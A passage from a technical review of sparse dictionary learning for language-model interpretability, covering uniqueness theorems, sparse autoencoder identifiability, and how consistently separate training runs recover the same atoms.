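The argument is simplest for k = 1. Every vector then lies on a line through one of the atoms, and p vectors, one on each line, fix the dictionary, because another dictionary with p atoms that fits the data must also have one atom on each line. With k = 2, each pair of atoms spans a plane. If the data include enough vectors from the plane of atoms a and b, some pair of atoms in the other dictionary must represent at least two that point in different directions, so that pair spans the same plane. The planes of {a, b} and {a, c}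 meet only in the line through a, so the other dictionary must have an atom on that line. Hillar and Sommer prove the general case by matching subspaces in this way.

For ten atoms used two at a time, the three formulas with C(p, k) give 135, 4,050 and 460 vectors. For 4,096 atoms used 40 at a time, the smallest result is about 10⁹⁸ vectors, while Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and much of their size comes from the counting argument in the proofs.

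Spielman and colleagues show that the requirement can be much smaller. For each atom, they consider the list of its coefficients across all the data. When the atoms are linearly independent and equal in number to the dimensions, any competing dictionary's lists must be mixtures of the original ones. Mixing the lists of two atoms nearly doubles the number of non-zero entries, because the atoms are usually active on different vectors. The original lists are therefore the sparsest, and any equally sparse alternative must use them. When the codes are very sparse, no method could succeed with many fewer than n log n vectors, because some atoms would probably never appear.

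They also describe an algorithm that provably finds the answer, but it needs more data, on the order of n² log² n vectors, and works only up to about √n active atoms per vector. The decomposition can therefore be unique in cases where this algorithm fails. The theorem requires a square dictionary, so it does not cover superposition.

For noisy data, Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the atoms of any competing dictionary must lie within a fixed multiple of ε of the true ones, if ε is small enough. They also show that the data need not include every set of k atoms, as long as the supports containing each atom share no other atom. For example, if 100 atoms are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, the ten rows and ten columns can serve as the supports, because each atom is the only one its row and column share. These 20 supports can replace the 17 trillion possible sets of ten. The data must still include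 a huge number of vectors for each support.

The theorem still applies, within limits, when the competing dictionary has more atoms than the true one. In the grid example, a dictionary of 105 atoms must include close matches for at least 95 of the true 100. The guarantee is much weaker when each atom belongs to more supports. If 4,096 atoms are arranged in a circle and each support consists of 40 consecutive atoms, each surplus atom reduces the number of guaranteed matches by up to 39, and about a hundred surplus atoms can reduce it to zero.

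A unique dictionary doesn't make every code unique. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions: the coordinate directions e₁ to e₅, and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. If the atoms are arranged in a circle and each data point combines only a neighbouring pair, the data can determine the dictionary uniquely. But e₁ + e₃ equals v − e₅, so this vector has two codes with two atoms each.

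They also prove that, for any support pattern that meets their condition, almost every choice of dictionary and coefficients gives a unique answer if n is at least 2k and the data set is large enough. The exceptions have zero probability when the dictionary entries and coefficients are drawn from continuous distributions. This is less reassuring for language models, because training optimizes the feature directions and might favour exact relations between them.

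Natural images offer some evidence that sparse decompositions can be unique even where the theorems don't apply. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 image patches to half their dimensions. A dictionary trained on the compressed vectors looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches produced the oriented stripes that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Compression had preserved the codes, as the theory predicts if they are unique.

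### Features that always occur together

The conditions on supports matter because co-occurrence can make a decomposition non-unique even when the data are plentiful and free of noise. Suppose (1,0) is a feature for "tree" and (0,1) is a feature for "sidewalk", and they always appear together, in amounts s and t that vary from scene to scene. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can replace them. The table gives three ways to write the scene with s = 4 and t = 5.

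| Atoms | Coefficients | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 4, 5 | 2 | 9 |
| (2,1)/√5 and (1,2)/√5 | 2.24, 4.47 | 2 | 6.71 |
| (2,−1)/√5 and (−1,2)/√5 | 9.69, 10.43 | 2 | 20.12 |

All three codes are exact. Requiring positive coefficients, as ReLU does, would not exclude the third pair of atoms, because its coefficients are positive whenever s and t are. The L1 norm differs between the pairs, but it can be lower for a wrong pair than for the true features. For example, if neither s nor t is ever more than twice the other, the second pair has an L1 norm of 0.75(s + t), compared with s + t for the true features.

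Trees and sidewalks that appear alone break the tie, but the correct dictionary's advantage may be very small. If one scene in 1,000 is a lone tree, having the correct "tree" atom lowers the average L0 by 0.001. The data then determine the correct dictionary in principle, but a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily miss it.

Uniqueness also depends on whether the amounts vary. Suppose lone trees, lone sidewalks and joint scenes are equally common, and every joint scene is exactly (1,1). The dictionaries {e₁, e₂}, {e₁, d} and {e₂, d} then all have an average L0 of 4/3, because each represents two of the three kinds of scene with one atom and the third with two. If the proportions in joint scenes vary, d alone can no longer represent them all, and {e₁, e₂} becomes the sparsest choice.

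Text fits these premises poorly in several ways. Many features presumably depend on each other without being inseparable. If "dog" never appears without "animal", but "animal" appears without "dog", then every support containing "dog" also contains "animal", and Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails. Replacing the "dog" atom with one for dog and animal combined would also reduce the number of active atoms by one whenever "dog" appears, so sparsity favours the combined atom. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have a separate uniqueness theorem for atomic features. Hierarchies like this one also affect how atoms change with dictionary size.

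Many concepts are rare. Two independent features that each occur once in a million tokens appear together about once in a trillion, so even 8 billion vectors would probably not include that pair, let alone every set of 40. The condition on shared supports is easier to meet, but a rare name that occurs only in one widely copied licence text would still fail it, because the name always appears with the same other features.

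Nobody knows p or k for a language model either, and k probably varies from token to token. The theorems establish uniqueness relative to chosen limits. In the "sidewalktree" example, the best dictionary for the same scenes depended on whether the total number of atoms or the number used per scene was limited more strictly.

### What sparse autoencoders can recover

The classical theorems compare a sparse dictionary with possible alternatives, regardless of the method that produced them. Newer work examines which dictionaries and codes minimise the loss of a sparse autoencoder, whose one-pass encoder restricts the codes it can compute. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple version with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assume that the true features are independent and non-negative, and that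 each is zero with probability S.

For certain regular arrangements of the features, the true directions provably minimise the loss, but the codes can still be wrong. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, leaving the vector (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature seems to be the strongest. The reconstruction error is zero, but the squared error in the strengths is 1.28.

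Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking and present it as a limitation of sparse autoencoders. But no other method could do better from that one vector, because the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector as the true strengths and are sparser.

The encoder partly causes the failure in their second example, which they call feature vanishing. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same vector as the true strengths. An iterative method could find this second code, whereas the autoencoder's code leaves a reconstruction error.

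Recovery becomes exact as S approaches 1, because a vector then almost never has more than one active feature, so features almost never interfere with each other. Cui and colleagues suggest that this extreme sparsity may be why sparse autoencoders work in practice. For less sparse features, they propose a modified loss that gives less weight to the more polysemantic coordinates, and report that it made atoms more interpretable.

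This theorem applies to conditions far from those in real dictionaries, which typically have tens or hundreds of active atoms per token. It also assumes that no two feature directions form an acute angle. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet this condition, so a model with 768-dimensional vectors could have no more than 1,536 features. The assumption excludes even the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart.

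*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that allows separate encoder and decoder weights and includes transcoders and crosscoders. Under extreme sparsity, the main part of the loss in this framework is zero if and only if the network perfectly reconstructs each feature when that feature is active alone.

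That condition concerns reconstruction and does not determine the atoms. An autoencoder whose atoms are the coordinate axes and their opposites reconstructs every vector, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v for any number v, so it meets the condition whatever the features are. Its decoder is the transpose of its encoder, so it also fits Cui and colleagues' setting. They state that the solution is unique under extreme sparsity when the autoencoder has exactly as many atoms as there are features. But if the features are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), four atoms rotated by 45 degrees from them also give zero loss with ReLU. A TopK rule with k = 1 would exclude the rotated atoms. Sparse features are therefore not enough for uniqueness, and the method must also enforce sparse codes.

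Training can also stop at a dictionary that is not optimal. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, two atoms and a rule that keeps only the highest score. If the first atom scores higher on both features, the second is never active. The first atom's best direction is a weighted average of the two features. When the features are perpendicular, equally common and receive equal scores from the first atom, this direction is halfway between them and misses half the squared length of each. A small change to the weights does not alter which atom scores higher, so the second atom stays dead. Reinitialising dead atoms, as Bricken and colleagues did, may help because an atom with a new starting direction might score higher on one of the features.

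Tang and colleagues prove that such local minima exist for every way of grouping features that an encoder can produce. They call the result "feature absorption", though the term usually means that a general atom fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its direction. Their analysis does not show how often training ends in one of these minima.

### Repeatable dictionaries and repeatable codes

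In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define a sparse autoencoder as nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, each with unlimited data, produce nearly the same atoms and codes up to order and sign. They compare runs with each other, rather than with the features that generated the data, because nobody can check what those features are for a real model. A sparse autoencoder that fails this test cannot reliably recover the true features, but one that passes might not recover them either, since every run might make the same mistake.

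They first prove that a stable dictionary can leave the codes ambiguous. They construct a dictionary from the perpendicular atoms e₁ to e_k and two more atoms in the plane of the last two. With k = 2, these could be the four atoms in the first two rows of the table above. The scene (4,5) would then have two codes, 4, 5 and 2.24, 4.47, each of which reconstructs it exactly with two atoms. For any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary, there is another continuous encoder that reconstructs every vector equally well but uses a different set of atoms for some of them. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that training produces them, but it means that researchers who compare only the atoms of two runs could miss a disagreement about which concepts are present in a text.

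Their positive result uses a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. The usual form covers every possible set of atoms, while theirs covers only the union of any two supports that occur in the data, which makes it possible to estimate from samples. They prove that two autoencoders have nearly the same atoms and codes under these conditions:

- Both satisfy the weaker property at some level δ below 1.
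- Both reconstruct almost every vector to within a small error ε.
- For each atom, some two supports have that atom and nothing else in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
- For each support, the coefficients vary in all k directions.

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. The atoms in each support of the first autoencoder span a flat patch, and low error forces some support in the second to span nearly the same patch. If two supports in the first autoencoder share exactly one atom, the matching supports in the second must also share exactly one atom, so those two atoms can be paired.

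Nelson and colleagues later formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original condition on the coefficients was too weak. The coefficients have to vary even among vectors that share a support in both autoencoders. They replaced the condition and repaired the proof. Lean has checked the main argument but not the lemma that connects it to the new condition.

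With 40 active atoms and vectors of length 1, the theorem requires the error ε to be below about 0.007, even in the most favourable case, where the atoms within each pair of supports are exactly perpendicular. The best autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on language model activations had a mean squared error of 0.148 on vectors scaled to length 1, which is a typical error of about 0.38. The theorem gives a reason to expect dictionaries to agree more as reconstruction improves, but its guarantee does not cover the dictionaries people use today.

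Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK autoencoder in three steps to bring it closer to classical dictionary learning:

1. AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative and a property and its opposite can share an atom.
2. A model they call iSAE adds a penalty on atoms that are active together but far from perpendicular.
3. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps similar to Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA.

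Each version was trained several times on the same data with different random seeds. The synthetic vectors had 768 dimensions and were exact sparse sums of atoms from a random dictionary of 4,096. The real vectors came from layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M, and each run on them used 512 million tokens, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. Two runs were compared by pairing their atoms and averaging the absolute cosine within pairs. They were also compared by the overlap of their supports, which is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

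| Model | Synthetic: atom similarity | Synthetic: support overlap | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: support overlap | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

iSAE-ME was almost perfectly repeatable on the synthetic data, but on Pythia it was the least repeatable of the four, slightly behind plain TopK, even though it had the lowest error. An overlap of 0.375 means two runs agree on about 22 of the 40 active atoms for a typical token. AbsTopK had the most stable atoms and codes on Pythia, and its runs agreed on about 31.

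Part of the improvement on synthetic data comes from how Nelson and colleagues generated the data. The true coefficients were negative about half the time, so a TopK autoencoder would have needed two atoms for each true direction, or 8,192 in total, but it had only 4,096. AbsTopK needs only one atom per direction. The features were also independent, the vectors contained no noise, and the autoencoder had the correct number of atoms. When the true atoms were instead grouped in clusters of similar directions, iSAE-ME's atom similarity fell from 0.999 to 0.932 and its support overlap from 0.997 to 0.873.

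To separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, the researchers recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. For AbsTopK on the synthetic data, this raised the support overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries agreed fairly well and most of the disagreement came from the one-pass encoder. On Pythia, the same change lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. The encoders there agreed more than one would expect from the dictionaries alone, perhaps because encoders trained the same way tend to choose the same code when several fit about equally well.

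On Pythia, the penalty on overlapping atoms raised the overlap between different runs' codes from 0.398 to 0.472 when matching pursuit computed the codes, but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.526 when the autoencoder computed them. With matching pursuit, the codes became more stable even though the atoms became slightly less similar between runs, which fits the theorem that stable atoms and stable codes are separate properties.

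Greater repeatability did not consistently make the autoencoders more useful either. On a benchmark for Pythia, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 in accuracy on sparse probing, which tests whether a few atoms can identify a known concept. Plain TopK did best at removing a spurious association from a classifier, and iSAE-ME did worst.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the failure of iSAE-ME on real activations mainly to optimisation, since a more expressive encoder reduced the error but made separate runs less alike. They add that 4,096 atoms may be too few to represent Pythia's vectors. A larger dictionary would help only if those vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. Otherwise, separate runs may be finding different approximations of equal quality, and better optimisation would not necessarily make them agree.

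## Whether repeated training finds the same atoms

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce dictionaries that partly agree. Published figures for the share of atoms that recur range from about 2% to 93%. This range reflects both real differences between dictionaries and different ways of counting.

### How to count a shared atom

The atoms of a dictionary come in arbitrary order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms. One way is to pair each atom in the first dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the second by cosine similarity, but several atoms may then get the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried both methods in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found nearly the same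 share of matching atoms, because most atoms' one-to-one partner is also their nearest neighbour.

The result depends much more on how researchers summarize the cosines afterwards. Suppose four pairs of atoms have cosines of 0.95, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, and their encoder rows have cosines of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The average cosine between the atoms is 0.70. Half of the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7 on the atoms alone, and a quarter pass if the encoder rows must reach it too. These measures can differ even more in real dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The average cosine between paired atoms was 0.45. For 67% of atoms, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7.

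A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, and no atom had a match above 0.7. A match above 0.7 is therefore not due to chance, but it is loose, because two atoms at 45 degrees share only half of their squared length.

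Similar directions also don't guarantee that two atoms fire on the same text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two atoms can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both autoencoders reconstruct every vector exactly. They propose comparing whole dictionaries by optimal transport, weighting each atom by its average squared coefficient and allowing that weight to be split among several partners. If one dictionary has a "weather" atom and the other has separate atoms for rain and snow, one-to-one matching leaves rain or snow without a partner, while transport can divide the weight of "weather" between them.

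The strictest test compares what the atoms do. For *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), Li removed an atom from a layer of an image model, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first one. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. The same comparison at the edited layer itself predicted the result almost perfectly, and there the error has a simple formula:

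error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two atoms, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across all tokens, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. Whatever r is, the error can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7, which most studies would count as shared, therefore has an error above 0.25 even if its atoms fire on exactly the same tokens.

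### Low and high estimates

Paulo and Belrose counted an atom as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 atoms each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and 42% of the atoms were shared. With 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. The proportion of unmatched atoms fell only slowly as they added more runs. With nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the atoms in an average dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

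Many of the unmatched atoms were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, although its cosine with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Atoms that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but anyone who trains a single dictionary probably misses some readable atoms that another run would find.

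Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much better agreement is possible and that researchers should report it routinely. They measure agreement by the average absolute cosine over one-to-one pairs of atoms. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 atoms, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, reached 0.80. This score is an average similarity, not the percentage of atoms shared, but the choice of measure explains only part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so these dictionaries would also score well with most thresholds.

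The rest of the difference probably comes from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose used twice as many atoms as Song and colleagues for the same model, and eight times as many for Llama. They also found that agreement falls as the number of atoms grows. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of atoms matched across five runs of a dictionary with only 15 atoms. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each kind of autoencoder and kept the one whose runs agreed best, so their 0.80 reflects careful tuning rather than typical performance.

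Agreement varied widely across atoms. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, atoms that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent atoms. Partners with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity at 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was about 0.1 or less.

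### Atoms that rarely come back

Estimating how often an atom recurs takes more than two training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active per token. For every atom in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About half of the atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

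The unstable atoms had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of atoms from the reconstruction, removing stable atoms damaged both clearly more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable atoms fire less often. Unstable atoms also tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable atoms and 11% of those of stable atoms, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable atoms and 32% of those of stable atoms. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the description alone.

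Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable atoms arise because different runs divide the same region of the space differently. They tested the idea on artificial 32-dimensional vectors built from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Each run recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane were too crowded to separate, and the atoms that represented them reappeared only about 25% of the time, though different runs placed these atoms in similar regions.

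In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also described other runs' unstable atoms well. But unstable atoms still spread over about 60% of the 768 available dimensions by a measure of effective dimension, compared with 80% for stable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their toy model shows how instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable atom arises that way.

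The share of unstable atoms fell at first with longer training, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The coding rule affected this share more than training length did.

| Coding rule | Average L0 | Explained variance | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
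| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty made atoms much more repeatable but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Paulo and Belrose had also found L1 dictionaries more repeatable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Many atoms in Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries rarely fired, which lowered the average repeatability, so the disagreement may be partly due to which atoms are counted.

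### The most important atoms in five models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the atoms that matter most to a model's predictions were less likely than atoms overall to be found again in another training run. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, they ranked atoms by how much the model's predictions worsened when an atom's coefficient was set to zero. Only 5% to 11% of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all atoms.

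The cause is a few enormous values that the early layers write into the activation vectors of certain tokens. These values draw attention away from other tokens, and models seem to rely on this. They also account for most of the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component alone accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of it.

A TopK autoencoder can build this one direction in many ways. Let the direction be (1, 0) and take the vector (6, 0). A dictionary with the atom (1, 0) reconstructs the vector with a coefficient of 6. A dictionary with the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can use a coefficient of 5 on each, because the second coordinates cancel. Pairs tilted at other angles work equally well with different coefficients, and so do larger groups of atoms. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, and TopK does not otherwise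 favour any solution that stays within its limit on active atoms. Each run therefore learns its own set of these atoms, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

The example also explains why the tiles look so important. Setting one of the two coefficients to zero leaves (3, 4), which keeps only half of the original value and adds a large second coordinate. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated these effects, the unwanted component alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. An atom can therefore rank near the top because removing it breaks a cancellation, rather than because the model uses a concept the atom represents.

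Tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they don't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable atoms contribute most to a dictionary's performance. A list of the 50 most important atoms may still consist almost entirely of tiles, even though a random group of atoms contains few.

An L1 penalty should discourage tiling, because the pair of atoms in the example has an L1 norm of 10, compared with 6 for the single atom. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2. The share of the top 50 atoms that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

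The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside it. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance even though they left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For the Qwen-Scope dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance is typically about 99 times higher outside the dominant direction than overall. The two shares are nearly equal when the test excludes vectors of extreme length, as Qwen-Scope's training did.

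Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, the share of the top 50 atoms that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of everything else also improved, by up to 34%, because the active atoms no longer had to rebuild the dominant direction. For an existing dictionary, excluding atoms that partly align with this direction from the ranking works almost as well.

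This correction improves the ranking of atoms more than the dictionary as a whole, since the share of all atoms that recur stays between 44% and 68%. The result also depends on how one disables an atom. Delisle and Tan tried replacing each non-zero coefficient with another of the same atom's non-zero values instead of with zero. Without any correction, 83% of the top 50 atoms then recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

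### More data and crowded neighbourhoods

Reconstruction stabilizes with much less training data than the atoms do. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of sharing. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference dictionary's, but only 17% of the atoms were shared. With 50 million tokens, 29% were shared. An L1 dictionary shared more of its atoms, with 28% at 5 million tokens and 47% at 50 million.

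These figures may make the smaller runs look better than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the atom has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. They also don't report how well two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens agree, so we can't tell how far 29% is from the best possible figure.

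Training many dictionaries to find the stable atoms takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 atoms on Pythia-70M, three for each sparsity level, and called an atom stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of atoms were stable in the dictionaries with 64 active per token, and 56% in those with 128. With 256 active, only 3.4% were stable, partly because more than two thirds of the atoms were dead. About 16% of the live atoms were stable.

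The best single predictor of an atom's stability was crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable atom, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing rate. A classifier that combined these two with four other statistics reached 87%. It was trained on Pythia-70M and worked nearly as well on Pythia-410M, but somewhat less well on GPT-2.

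Lim and colleagues had expected isolated atoms to be the most stable, because a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to choose directions. Gerasimov and colleagues explain instability in a similar way, and the result is evidence against the simplest form of their explanation. A crowded atom might seem stable merely because another atom is always nearby, so Lim and colleagues checked which tokens the matched atoms fired on. The typical correlation between the coefficients of matched atoms was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions, while the next-best candidate had a correlation of almost zero. They suggest that crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every run to use many atoms to represent them. All of their runs used the same data order, which probably made the atoms easier to match.

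### Attempts to make runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping every atom inside the convex hull of the data, so that each atom is a weighted average of actual vectors. In practice, each atom is an average of fixed K-means cluster centres, plus a small permitted deviation. In tests on image models, this gave more stable dictionaries than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

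Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found another explanation for the improvement. Every archetypal run started with the same cluster centres as its atoms, so the dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary autoencoders started from different random atoms. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia-160M and added an ordinary TopK autoencoder that also started from the cluster centres. Distance in the table is one minus the average cosine between paired atoms.

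| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 91.4% |

When runs shared a starting point, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the vectors much better. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run was 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The archetypal constraint had slowed the runs' convergence. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and pictures of rabbits in one image model, without tuning the settings, so the constraint may do better elsewhere. But a shared start can make any method look stable, so they recommend tracking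 the distance between runs throughout training.

Pooling combines dictionaries from several runs, since single runs differ. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. With a modest number of source dictionaries, the pooled dictionary had few unstable atoms and explained about as much variance as a normal run. Dictionaries made from the least repeatable atoms reconstructed much worse. However, when the pooled dictionary was trained further, some of its atoms became less repeatable again, so atoms that few runs find may still help reconstruction.

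In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the one-pass encoder because they suspect that its amortisation gap pushes the atoms in different directions in different runs. For each vector, they compute the code with an accelerated form of ISTA, recompute its non-zero coefficients without the L1 penalty to undo shrinkage, and then update the dictionary. A further penalty keeps atoms that fire together from becoming too similar.

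On two language models and two image models, the average cosine between paired atoms was 0.84, and the average correlation between their coefficients was 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six other kinds of autoencoder, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure. The method therefore mainly improves agreement between runs on which atoms a given input contains. Nelson and colleagues had found that an iterative encoder made runs on Pythia agree less, but their encoder was a learned approximation with only five steps.

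The method's results depend heavily on its individual parts. On Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms, iterative coding alone left 9,767 atoms dead, and the average cosine between runs was 0.29. Recomputing the coefficients raised the cosine to 0.84, but 3,191 atoms were duplicates. The penalty on similar atoms removed all the duplicates and lowered the cosine to 0.81, which suggests that duplicates can inflate such scores. The method takes longer to train than an ordinary autoencoder, and Choi and colleagues have not tried it on models with billions of parameters.

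### What disagreement between runs implies

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that high agreement is attainable and that even a merely useful description is more valuable if it can be reproduced. Which view is right depends on which of several possible reasons explains why atoms fail to recur.

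Some unstable atoms are probably noise, reflecting little more than the random start. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, and a readable description doesn't rule out noise. But noise is a poor explanation for the atom that fires on Supreme Court citations, or for unstable atoms that improve the reconstruction.

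A dictionary may also be too small to hold every feature, so each run learns a different subset. Song and colleagues simulated this with 800 true features and 80 atoms. The average cosine was 0.60 between runs and 0.75 between atoms and their closest true features. If this explanation is right, atoms that appear in only one run can still represent real features, and combining runs would uncover more of them. The explanation also fits the finding that rare atoms recur least, because a small dictionary leaves out rare features first.

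The tiles are the clearest case of a free choice of basis. Every run represents the same direction, but the TopK objective doesn't determine which atoms add up to it. Individual tiles don't merit their own labels, but the direction they form together is real and easy to find by other methods. In such cases, the set of atoms is the right thing to interpret, and a different objective can remove the freedom to choose between sets, as the L1 penalty did.

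The most sceptical explanation for disagreement between training runs is that the vectors are not sparse sums of a fixed list of directions, so there is no correct dictionary to find. Choi and colleagues' method recovered artificial dictionaries almost perfectly under all 16 conditions they tried, yet runs on real activations still disagreed noticeably. They mention this explanation as possible, along with real activations having more concepts and more uneven frequencies than their artificial data. Better training has reduced the disagreement considerably, so low agreement between runs of any one kind of autoencoder is weak evidence that no correct dictionary exists. Disagreement that remains after such improvements is stronger evidence, but a dictionary that is too small could also cause it, and we can't yet tell the two causes apart.

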